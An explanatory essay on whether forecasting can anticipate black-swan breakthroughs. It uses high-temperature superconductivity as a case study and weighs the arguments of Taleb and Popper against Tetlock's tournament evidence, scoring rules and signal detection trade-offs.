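# Can forecasting anticipate black-swan breakthroughs, and what can it contribute if it cannot?

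## What counts as a black swan, a breakthrough and an explicit forecast

A black swan is a rare, high-impact event that lay outside what people expected. The term comes from the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, and people now use it for market crashes, wars and pandemics as well as for discoveries and inventions. Since the early 2010s, psychologists have run large tournaments in which people assign numerical probabilities to future events and are scored afterwards. People disagree about whether such probabilities are any use against black swans, particularly scientific and technical breakthroughs. Much of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different things, so this section begins with definitions.

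### Black swans, and for whom

Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, sets three conditions for a black swan. The event is an outlier, meaning nothing in the past could convincingly point to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people invent explanations that make it look predictable.

Whether an event is an outlier depends on whose expectations it is measured against. In the second edition of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb says the worst misreading of his idea is to look for an event that would be a black swan for every observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. His other stock example is the slaughter of a turkey, which is a complete surprise to the turkey but not to the butcher, who knew the date all along. Calling an event a black swan therefore requires saying for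 whom and as of when, since expectations can change within weeks.

Some readers take the condition very strictly. Udland (2014), in the Business Insider article *Nassim Taleb*, objects to a bank's quarterly chart of "black swan" risks, arguing that acknowledging an event's possibility already means it can't be one. On that reading, forecasting a black swan is impossible by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate. That seems too strict, because people can acknowledge a possibility in principle and still be astonished when it comes true.

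Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the best-known forecasting tournaments, places swans on a scale from white to black. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) discusses an American intelligence report on the world of 2030, whose "black swans" were pandemics, nuclear terrorism, solar storms and the collapse of the European Union. These seemed greyish to him because any well-informed group would have drawn up much the same list. His own examples of truly black swans included a conclusive demonstration of parallel universes and a human lifespan of nearly 200 years. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, later placed the COVID-19 pandemic nearer to white than to black, because warnings of such a pandemic had appeared in microbiology textbooks twenty years earlier.

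Unlike the strict definition, the scale leaves room for probabilities, but it does not distinguish between two situations that matter for forecasting. An observer may have thought of an event and given it a tiny probability, which may be too low. Or the observer may never have thought of it, and then the only probability that covers it is the catch-all for outcomes not on the forecaster's list. Tetlock illustrates how such lists can fail with the RAND Corporation, whose experts in the 1960s predicted permanent lunar bases and a single cure for cancer but missed the internet and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

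### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

In ordinary use, a breakthrough is a discovery or invention that quickly makes possible something that was not possible before. Counting or predicting breakthroughs requires a more measurable definition, and researchers have settled on three.

One is a jump in a measured trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

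size in years = (new record − value the old trend would have given) ÷ (old rate of progress per year)

Explosives, for instance, took about a thousand years to go from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had around 4,500 times its power. The size of a jump doesn't measure its importance, though. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of some 400 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it ran at a loss for years until its owners sold it. Grace's project found no jump caused by penicillin. The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. Grace notes that the sizes of naval ships had been growing along something like a hyperbola, and against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

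A second meaning is a new combination of ideas. Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, track this by looking for pairs of research concepts that begin to appear in the same papers. These pairs can be observed as they form, but only some lead to breakthroughs. Maillart and colleagues state that they forecast the pairs, as precursors, and not the breakthroughs themselves.

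The third meaning is a work whose impact others recognise later, usually through its citation pattern. This is perhaps closest to what people care about, but nobody can apply it when the work first appears. A forecaster who is very good at predicting new pairs of concepts may therefore have no skill at predicting which papers will matter in twenty years, or when a record will jump.

### Explicit forecasts and their scores

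An explicit forecast is a numerical probability, or a full distribution, for an outcome defined clearly enough that people can settle later whether it happened. An example is "There is a 2% chance that a laboratory reports, and a second laboratory confirms, a superconductor above 77 K by the end of 1987." "Superconductors could improve dramatically" doesn't qualify, because it gives no probability and doesn't define the improvement. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of the same class have happened, and then adjust for whatever is special about the case.

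Such forecasts can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster who gives every event the base rate is calibrated but doesn't discriminate. Tetlock and colleagues express discrimination as a trade-off between hits and false alarms. In their rough illustration, when each group sets its alarm threshold to catch half of the events that happen, superforecasters (people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts) raise false alarms for 16% of non-events and ordinary forecasters for 31%.

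The two usual scores each combine both qualities in one number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

The two behave very differently for rare events. Suppose there are 100 questions, each about a different possible breakthrough, and exactly one breakthrough happens. The totals over all 100 questions are as follows.

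| Forecasts | Total Brier score | Total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every question | 0.990 | −5.60 |
| 0.01% on every question | 1.000 | −9.22 |
| 0% on every question | 1.000 | minus infinity |
| 10% on ten questions, including the one that came true, and 0.1% on the other ninety | 0.900 | −3.34 |

A forecaster who gives every breakthrough a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated here, and one who says 0.01% is too low by a factor of a hundred. The Brier score barely separates these two from each other or from a forecaster who calls all 100 events impossible. The logarithmic score gives the hundredfold error a heavy penalty and the claim of impossibility an infinite one. The forecaster in the bottom row does best on both scores because she narrowed the field to ten candidates and still got the frequencies about right.

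Tetlock's tournaments used the Brier score, which works for the events they covered, those that question writers judged between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues accept that a programme aimed at rare disasters would need a different scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score.

### What could anyone have asked about superconductors in 1985?

"Foreseeing a breakthrough" can mean at least four things:

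- that some breakthrough will come in a given period
- that a stated capability will arrive
- when it will arrive
- by what mechanism it will arrive

High-temperature superconductivity is a good case to try these on, because the surprise was large and the people involved left detailed accounts.

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below some critical temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, in mercury, at about 4 K (four degrees above absolute zero). By 1973 the record had crept up to a little over 23 K, in a compound of niobium and germanium, and there it stuck. The accepted explanation, the BCS theory of 1957, has electrons pairing up with the help of vibrations in the crystal. In its simplest form it gives the critical temperature as roughly

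T = θ · exp(−1/λ)

where θ is a temperature that reflects how fast the crystal can vibrate and λ is the strength of the coupling between electrons and vibrations. With typical values, θ = 500 K and λ = 1/3, the result is about 25 K. According to Grace, physicists understood the theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K.

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, began looking for superconductors among metal oxides in 1983. They spent two years on nickel compounds without success and began to wonder whether the material they wanted existed at all (Bednorz and Müller, 1987, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*). In late 1985 Bednorz came across a French paper on an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper, which its discoverers had studied for use in catalysis. By early 1986 he and Müller had samples whose resistance started to drop at 35 K. Audiences were sceptical until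 a group in Tokyo confirmed the result that November. In 1987 C. W. Chu in Houston, M. K. Wu in Alabama and their teams replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached superconductivity at 93 K (*Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors*, 2015).

Even in this case, which event counts as the breakthrough depends on the definition. The new combination of ideas, superconductivity in a layered copper oxide, dates from 1986, but the big jump in the trend came in 1987. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the 1986 material 26 years ahead of the earlier trend, which had risen by 0.41 K a year, and the 1987 material a further 140 years ahead. The rise from 35 K to 93 K equals about 141 years of progress at that rate, and subtracting the year between the two materials gives 140.

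The 30 K limit was not very firm. The Russian physicist Vitaly Ginzburg had worked on the problem since 1964, and in his 2003 Nobel lecture, published as Ginzburg (2018), he points out that the simple formula holds only when the coupling is weak. He also thought electrons might pair by some means other than crystal vibrations. In 1976 he wrote that general theory suggested critical temperatures of up to around 300 K, or room temperature. A recent calculation over 20,000 metals, described in CFM's *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*, puts the ceiling at ordinary pressure near 100 to 120 K even for conventional superconductors, which rely on vibrations. So 30 K looks like a rule of thumb, drawn from typical values, that many people had come to treat as a law. A forecaster in 1985 would have heard quite different answers depending on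 whom she asked.

In 1985, a forecaster could have asked, "Will some material beat the record by more than ten years' worth of progress before 1991?" There was also a rough base rate. AI Impacts finds one earlier jump of that size, in 1941, and one in about 75 years gives a probability of roughly 6 or 7% for a five-year period. A single past case is weak evidence, and the series had no precedent for a jump worth 140 years of progress.

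The capability was just as easy to state, because Ginzburg and others already had a threshold in mind, 77.4 K, the boiling point of nitrogen. Anyone could have asked whether a material would ever superconduct above that temperature. The threshold mattered because liquid nitrogen is "considerably cheaper" than the liquid helium that older superconductors needed, according to the Nobel Prize press release on Bednorz and Müller's award.

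Adding a date to the question would have been easy, but it would have made the question much harder to answer. At 0.41 K a year, the record superconducting temperature would have taken about another 130 years to rise from 23.3 K to 77.4 K, reaching it in the 2110s, but the rise took only two years. Ginzburg wrote in 1976 that the next decade would be crucial, and in 1984 that the search could readily lead to unexpected discoveries. But he attached no probability to this, said at the same time that the theory's predictions were vague, and later admitted that he had not expected success within two years. Extrapolating the trend would have failed afterwards as well. AI Impacts measures a new rate of 5.7 K a year from 1986 on, but according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, the record at ordinary pressure then stayed at about 133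 K for more than thirty years.

The mechanism is harder, and it helps to separate the material from the physics. "Will the first superconductor above 77 K be a layered compound?" was a fair question in 1985, since Ginzburg had named layered compounds as the most promising. Every physicist would have understood the question "Will it be a copper oxide?", but by Ginzburg's account nobody had proposed those compounds. *The battle of High Temperature Superconductivity* (2015) says that no educated physicist, with one or two possible exceptions, would have bet a cent on them. The exceptions were presumably Bednorz and Müller in Zurich, who had copper on a short list with nickel and iron. Chance also played a part. In 1979 a Moscow institute made a closely related copper oxide that superconducts at about 36 K, but nobody there noticed because they never cooled it below the temperature of liquid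 nitrogen.

A forecaster could easily have asked "will the electrons pair by Ginzburg's mechanism?", but nobody could have scored the answer. Ginzburg reported in 2003 that the mechanism in the copper oxides was still obscure, and *The battle of High Temperature Superconductivity* still described the theory as an ongoing war in 2015. Nobody in 1985 had reason to single out the yttrium compound that would later superconduct above 90 K, and for nearly everyone it belonged in the catch-all category.

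In 1985 a careful forecaster could have given a defensible probability, perhaps a few per cent, of finding a superconductor that worked above 77 K within ten years, without knowing what it would be made of. The disagreement over black swans is about whether that would count as anticipating the breakthrough. One view is that it is enough to get the distribution right, meaning how often surprises come and how large they are, including the fat tail in which a few extreme cases account for much of the total. The other is that a forecast which does not name the event has missed what mattered. The bare probability could have helped a funder decide how much to spend on the search for new materials, but it could not have helped Bednorz decide which powders to mix.

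## The view that breakthroughs cannot be foreseen

In 1985 no forecaster could have named the compound that would superconduct at 93 K. According to one long-standing view, better data would not have helped, because describing a discovery in advance amounts to making it. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this argument in 1957. Fifty years later, Taleb combined it with a statistical argument about rare events and concluded that people should prepare for black swans instead of trying to predict them. Some economists had reached a similar position through a different argument.

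### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper's target was historicism, his name for the view that the social sciences exist mainly to predict history and can do so by finding the laws or trends behind it. Marxism was the main example. Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, sums up the argument in five steps:

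1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism has the wrong aim, and it collapses.

Popper calls step 2 the decisive one and defends it in two ways. His informal defence is that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He thought this was sound but not a logical proof. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had known clearly what the internet was and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

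In the formal defence, which the preface only sketches, Popper claims that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, to find out next year's results, a predictor would have to do next year's work, and it would finish too late for the answer to count as a prediction. Popper extends this claim to groups of predictors that study one another, and so to whole societies.

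Popper acknowledged that his argument applies to history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it, and that economists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He did not deny that trends exist or that watching them is useful, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He argued that a trend itself needs explaining, so it can't support an unconditional prediction. He also accepted that the world might be fully determined for an observer outside it, but he thought he had ruled out complete prediction from within.

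### Predicting the wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* applies the same idea to inventions. Anyone who predicts the wheel has to say what a wheel is, and in doing so invents it. The general principle, quoted by Virmajoki (2023) in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, covers only discoveries that consist essentially in working out a radically new concept.

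Many breakthroughs don't meet that condition. Superconductivity above 77 K, for example, needed a new material but no new concept. The discovery of Neptune is a clearer case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in connection with Popper's theory of testing. In the nineteenth century, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier assumed that Newton's mechanics was correct and used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be. Galle, at the Berlin observatory, then found it there. Adams and Leverrier had used scientific methods to predict what would be discovered.

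A defender of Popper could answer that the calculation was the discovery and that Galle only checked it. But until someone looked, the planet's existence was probable rather than certain. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers could have blamed the atmosphere, or an asteroid belt that hid the planet.

Virmajoki describes another version of the argument, similar to one that Finocchiaro made in 1973, which needs no new concepts. Suppose a theory T implies that scientists will find D. People who don't yet believe D lack sufficient reason to believe T, so they can't use T to predict D. Once someone finds D, they have their reason, but then it is too late to predict anything. This works only if belief is all or nothing. If T implies D, then

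P(D) ≥ P(T)

and a forecaster who gives the theory a 20% chance must give the discovery at least 20%. She can do that without believing either of them.

### Taleb's version

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb imagines a Stone Age planner who has to write a report on the future for his tribe. He must predict the wheel or miss nearly everything that matters, but if he can predict it, he already knows what a wheel looks like and how to build one.

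Taleb also restates the point using the law of iterated expectations from statistics, under which someone who expects to expect something later already expects it now. In his example, a woman who is certain she will learn tomorrow that her boyfriend has been cheating already believes it, so she will act on it today.

The law is correct, but it doesn't rule out forecasts. It requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a forecaster in 1985 gives a 4% chance to a superconductor above 77 K by the end of 1995. She expects a 4% chance that by then she will be certain it happened, and a 96% chance that she will be certain it didn't. The average is 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0 = 0.04, her original forecast. The law only rules out expecting to change one's mind in a particular direction. The example of the boyfriend seems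 to rule out more because the woman is certain from the outset.

Taleb also has a weaker form of the argument. To predict a technology, people must know something about it, and that knowledge would "almost automatically" let them start developing it. That may be true, but people can start developing a technology without knowing whether they will succeed. Virmajoki gives the example of fusion power, where people pay for expensive experiments to find out whether fusion will ever be commercially useful.

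Taleb remarks that once mathematicians hear that someone has proved a difficult theorem, other proofs often follow, because knowing that a solution exists is a big part of the solution. But a mathematician can know that a proof exists and still fail to find one, so knowing that something is possible is different from knowing how to do it.

*On the Plumage of Birds* also argues from competition. If everybody could see which restaurant idea would make a fortune, someone would already have opened the restaurant. Likewise, if people had thought the attacks of September 11 conceivable the day before, they would have locked the cockpit doors. This is a good argument wherever rivals or enemies react to what others expect. It is much weaker for discoveries about nature, because a copper oxide superconducts at the same temperature whether or not anyone expects it to. A credible forecast might well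 have sped up the discovery of these superconductors by encouraging more people to look.

### Does the logic prove that surprises will come?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a blunter objection to step 2. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and don't have now. Nobody has it now, trivially, but the definition doesn't show that any such knowledge will appear, or that nobody can predict what people will come to accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because it's impossible to know the answers one doesn't know. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the class can't answer.

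The article concedes that the past is full of knowledge that nobody anticipated, and that more will probably come. This seems right, but the support for it is historical, not logical. Dan Gardner says in *Future Babble*, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *I can calculate the movement of the stars but not the madness of men* (2013), that decades of failed predictions have bolstered Popper's case. Taleb gives many examples of failed forecasts. An official told him that in January 2004 his department had forecast that oil would be $27 a barrel twenty-five years later. By June the price had doubled, and the department simply changed its forecast to $54. Failures like this are evidence that forecasters are bad at a task, and a better record could overturn that evidence, but they don't strengthen a logical proof.

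Step 1 is hard to deny, but Herbert Marcuse thought it proved less than Popper supposed. In *Historical Laws* (1959), he objected that science changes history only when a society takes it up, which depends on the society's needs and capabilities, and these follow observable trends. Observing those trends could help a forecaster once an invention exists, but uptake can also be surprising. Taleb mentions the Segway, an electric scooter that was supposed to transform cities and didn't, and argues that forecasting the spread of a technology means forecasting fads.

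The main reply to Popper and MacIntyre is that their argument concerns the content of a discovery, so it doesn't prevent anyone from giving a probability that a described capability will arrive. As the Mises Wire article notes, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. Similarly, the Stone Age planner could write, "One day two people will move a load that now takes twenty." That describes much of what the wheel is for without describing a wheel, and his chief could bet on it. Both would have little evidence for setting the odds, but they could make the prediction without contradicting themselves.

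### Capabilities that nobody has described

The reply works for flight, which people had described for centuries before anyone managed it, but it is much weaker when nobody has thought of the capability. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know*, on Nicholas Rescher's book *Unknowability*, gives the example of the Romans, who had never conceived of an electronic computer and so could predict nothing about its effects on society. Rescher argues that people's concepts limit their questions as well as their answers.

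This view may be slightly too strong. Without any concept of electronics, a Roman could have asked whether anyone would ever build a device that adds up accounts faster than a trained clerk, and later generations could have scored his forecast. But he could have written thousands of similar questions, about faster ships or cures for fever, and he had no particular reason to pick this one. Even if he had picked it, he could have inferred almost nothing from "faster accounts" about what computers went on to do.

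The laser shows that even after an invention exists, people can fail to foresee its most important uses. In Taleb's telling, Charles Townes wanted to split light beams, and his colleagues teased him about how irrelevant the result was. Surgeons later used lasers to repair detached retinas, and engineers used them to read compact discs. When a journalist asked Townes decades later whether he had been thinking of retinas, he said no. So a forecaster could have accurately estimated the probability that someone would build a laser and still have missed most of what made it important.

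The standards for judging what is plausible can also change. Virmajoki reports the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's argument, which Shaw has recently restated, that people judge a research programme by present knowledge, but the programme may overturn that knowledge if it succeeds, as Galileo's did. A probability based on accepted theory will then be too low for the breakthroughs that refute the theory, much as the supposed 30 K limit would have misled a forecaster about superconductors.

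Confident claims of impossibility have the same problem. Auguste Comte, the founder of positivism, declared that humanity would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Soon afterwards, the spectroscope began to reveal it. Popper's argument doesn't apply to Comte's mistake, because Comte could describe the capability and was wrong only about its probability, which he had in effect put at zero.

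If nobody has described a capability, even by its function, forecasters cannot estimate its probability specifically. They can only assign a probability to a catch-all category for outcomes nobody has listed. Popper and MacIntyre are right about these cases, but it is unclear how many breakthroughs are among them. High-temperature superconductivity, the standard example of a shock in physics, mostly does not belong in this group.

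### Too few cases to learn from

Taleb's second argument does not depend on Popper's. Estimating how often something happens requires past cases, and rare events supply few. His example in *The Black Swan* is reinsurers, which cover other insurers against catastrophes. If a huge catastrophe comes once a century, reinsurers can learn very little about its frequency from twenty years without one.

A simple calculation supports his claim. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the probability of twenty years without one is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the probability is about 98%. Twenty years without a catastrophe are therefore only weak evidence about which rate is correct, although the two rates differ tenfold and call for very different premiums.

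Breakthroughs have the same problem. The five-year base rate of 6 or 7% for superconductors rested on a single earlier jump. If jumps occur independently and at a constant rate, the usual 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 0.2% to 31%. Someone deciding whether to build a laboratory would want to know which end of that range is nearer the truth, but the record doesn't show this. Pooling many technologies provides more cases but requires assuming that the technologies are alike.

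Taleb adds that past results are biased in a predictable direction. Catastrophe insurers look more profitable than they are, because the worst year hasn't come yet. Biotechnology companies look less profitable than they may turn out to be, because past revenues don't include a cure for cancer. He concludes that the probabilities of very rare events "are not computable". The arithmetic supports a somewhat weaker claim, that a short record leaves these probabilities uncertain by a factor of ten or a hundred. An estimate that uncertain is no better than none for some decisions, but even an upper limit of 31% is useful for others.

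### Uncertainty without calculable probabilities

Economists have a version of this scepticism that doesn't depend on the logic of discovery. Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in 1937, in a passage that Commoncog's *Forecasting Under Uncertainty* reprints. He wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention. He considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain, the weather only moderately so, and roulette not uncertain at all. John Kay and Mervyn King revived the idea in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), arguing that in many important decisions people can't even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach a probability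 to each.

Commoncog illustrates the difference with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours, and drawing a red ball wins $100. Most people choose the first urn. But if a player had to use the second urn and could choose the winning colour, she could pick it by tossing a coin and have exactly a one-half chance of winning, whatever the mix. So unknown odds don't always rule out a usable probability. This method depends on knowing that the urn contains only two colours, though, and nobody can list all the possible future inventions.

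Keynes claimed that there is no scientific basis for calculating these probabilities. People can still estimate them by judgement, and whether those judgements are any good is an empirical question. Tetlock and Joseph Cerniglia, quoted by Commoncog, describe how the American intelligence research agency IARPA tested this. Its advisers accepted the sceptics' point that every event was unique, but treated "allegedly unique events" as a class. If probabilities for such events were meaningless, it should have been impossible to find forecasters who are consistently better than others, train people to improve, build superior teams, or beat a simple average of forecasts with an algorithm. All four proved possible.

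That is a strong answer to the claim that one-off events never have meaningful probabilities, but it does little to answer Keynes on copper prices or new inventions, because he was looking twenty years ahead. According to Commoncog, Tetlock's own research finds that forecasts more than about five years out do roughly as well as chance.

Werther (2013), a professor of strategic management, argues in *When Black Swans Aren't* that Taleb's philosophical claim that large, rare events can't be forecast is itself harmful, because professions that accept it build their methods on it and stop trying to improve. He sees events that nobody can yet forecast as areas for improvement rather than proof of a limit. This is a fair warning against giving up early, but his evidence is thin. He cites Nate Silver, who correctly called every state in the 2012 American presidential election, but election forecasters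 have polls and a long record of earlier elections to work from. He also says that some crisis forecasters foresaw events that Taleb calls unpredictable, which means little without a count of their false alarms.

Taleb's view is also less absolute than the one Werther attacks. He allows that many rare events have a structure people can learn about, even if they can't easily compute the probability. He calls these events "gray swans" and thinks that people who know they are possible are no longer surprised by them.

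### Preparing instead of predicting

Taleb argues that people often can't tell how likely a rare event is, but can work out what it would do to them. He doesn't know the odds of an earthquake in San Francisco, for example, but he can imagine the damage. So he would base decisions on consequences and "invest in preparedness, not in prediction", an approach he credits to two friends at the US Department of Defense, Andy Marshall and Andrew Mays. He warns that trying to predict particular black swans tends to leave people more exposed to the ones they didn't predict.

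Taleb's advice depends on which kind of surprise a person faces. In banking, catastrophe insurance and the military, surprises are mostly bad, so the aim is to limit losses by buying insurance or getting out. In scientific research, venture capital and some kinds of publishing, losses are small and known, while gains are occasionally enormous. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Black Swan* gives the example of a drug company, whose investors can lose only what they put in but could multiply their money many times over if the company found a cure for cancer. In these fields, Taleb recommends making as many small bets as possible, tinkering, and seizing opportunities as they appear.

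He combines the two in an investment strategy he calls a barbell, which puts 85 to 90% of an investor's money in something extremely safe, such as Treasury bills, and spreads the rest over many highly speculative bets. Suppose someone with $100,000 keeps $90,000 safe and makes ten bets of $1,000 each. Whatever happens, she still has the $90,000. If one bet returns fifty times its stake and the others return nothing, she has $140,000. She doesn't need to forecast which bet will succeed.

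She does need some idea of whether the bets are worth making. If a success returns fifty times the stake, each bet breaks even on average at a 2% chance of success. At 0.2%, she would get back about $1,000 of her $10,000 on average. Taleb would object that research payoffs, unlike those of lottery tickets, have no known upper limit, and an unlimited payoff would upset the calculation. But he also warns against overpaying, as publishers do when they give a $10 million advance, or investors did in the dot-com bubble. Judging that a price is too high requires some view of how often such bets succeed and how much they return. She therefore still needs a probability to choose the bets, but a rough one is enough because the barbell limits the damage if her view is wrong.

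## The view that better probability estimates still help

Even the barbell investor needs a rough probability for her bets. Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers think people can learn to give much better probabilities than they usually do, and they have a large body of scored forecasts to support this. They claim that better probabilities for ordinary events are worth having, and that decisions about extraordinary events also rest on probabilities, even if nobody writes them down. They don't claim that anyone can foresee black swans.

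### The intelligence tournaments

In 2005 Tetlock published a study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, who were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the study gave experts little incentive to do their best, since it promised them anonymity and had no public winners or losers.

IARPA then funded a competition, from 2011 to 2015, in which five university teams put probabilities on questions such as "Who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?" and were ranked by their average Brier scores. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. It recruited thousands of volunteers, who made over a million forecasts, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). On more than 400 questions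 over the four years, its average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of an official control group, the rival teams, and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information, as Tetlock and colleagues report in their 2022 reply to Taleb.

Those percentages are easier to understand with an example. Forecasters had to estimate the chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. He didn't, so a forecaster who had given him a 60% chance of staying scored 0.4² = 0.16. Lowering that score by 25% would have required a forecast of about 65%, and lowering it by 70% would have required about 78%. That is a real improvement, but even the 78% forecast leaves a 22% chance that he would lose the presidency.

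The best forecasters' accuracy also doesn't look like luck. Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, into elite teams. If they had just been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that this didn't happen in either of two successive years. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters in that 2015 study could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

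These results provide little evidence about black swans because IARPA deliberately excluded rare events. It chose questions with probabilities between 10% and 90% so that they would be neither hopeless nor trivial. Tetlock and colleagues give "Will more than 100 million people die in a nuclear war tomorrow?" as an example of a question that was too easy, because nearly everyone would get it right.

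Some of the methods that won the tournaments may also work badly on rare events. Mellers and colleagues found that the best behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. Updating helps when news arrives bit by bit, as it does before an election. A forecaster following the superconductivity record between 1973 and 1986 would have had almost nothing to update on. The project also trained people to begin with several reference classes, which are hard to find for something new.

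A larger problem is the way the project combined forecasts. By the estimate in *Forecasting Tournaments*, its statistical methods added 35% to accuracy over a plain average, while recruitment, training and teamwork added about 10% each. The most successful method took the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and raised it to a power:

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(a/n)

where each o is one forecaster's odds, p/(1 − p), and the team estimated a from the data. When a is greater than 1, the formula pushes the group's forecast towards 0 or 1, on the reasoning that the group as a whole knows more than its average member. Take a = 2 as an illustration. A group whose members all say 70% then gets a combined forecast of 84%, which is a modest change. But a group whose members all say 1% gets about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. If 1% was right, the formula has introduced a hundredfold error of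 the kind that the Brier score barely notices. A team could estimate a different power for rare events, but only if it had enough of them to learn from.

### Hits and false alarms

In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that used sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues replied that the programme was always meant to help intelligence analysts answer questions about the near future, not to assess extreme risks. They compared Taleb's complaint to dismissing a method that improves people's eyesight by 30% because those people still can't spot predators miles away. They also noted that Taleb had praised Tetlock's 2005 study, which used the same Brier score, when the results made experts look bad.

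Their main argument comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell signals from noise from how readily she sounds the alarm. Suppose a forecaster has some level of suspicion about every possible event. On average she is more suspicious of the events that will happen, but the two groups overlap. She sounds the alarm whenever her suspicion passes a threshold, c. If suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, then

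hit rate = Φ(d′ − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c)

Here the hit rate is the share of real events that she warned about, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that she warned about. Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A larger d′ means a better forecaster. Tetlock and colleagues set d′ at 1.0 for superforecasters and 0.5 for ordinary forecasters, which they call rough approximations, and get these trade-offs:

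| Hit rate | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

(The formula gives 69%, not 67%, for ordinary forecasters in the middle row.)

On this view, forecasters and decision makers have different jobs. Forecasters try to lower the false-alarm rate for any given hit rate. Decision makers choose how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more disasters, because only they can say how much worse it is to miss a disaster than to prepare for one that never comes. Taleb wants society to accept many more false alarms when the whole system is at risk, which is a position on the decision makers' choice. Tetlock and colleagues therefore call his programme and theirs complementary.

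They are right that the two goals don't conflict, but the table also partly supports Taleb. In the top row the better forecaster halves the false alarms, while in the bottom row she reduces them only from 96% to 90%. Someone determined to catch 99% of catastrophes will prepare for nearly everything whichever forecaster they use, so forecasting skill helps the most cautious decision makers least.

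The rates in the table also hide how rare the events are. If a fraction p of the possible events actually happen, then

false alarms per true alarm = F(1 − p) / (H × p)

where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. With the hit rate fixed at 50%, the results are:

| Base rate | False alarms per true alarm, superforecasters | False alarms per true alarm, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
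| 1 in 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 32 | 61 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 320 | 619 |

The first two rows roughly correspond to the questions in the intelligence tournaments, where a superforecaster's warning deserves attention. When the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, she raises about 320 false alarms for each true one, and her warning lifts the probability only from 0.1% to about 0.3%. She still raises about half as many false alarms as the ordinary forecaster, but both would soon be known for false alarms.

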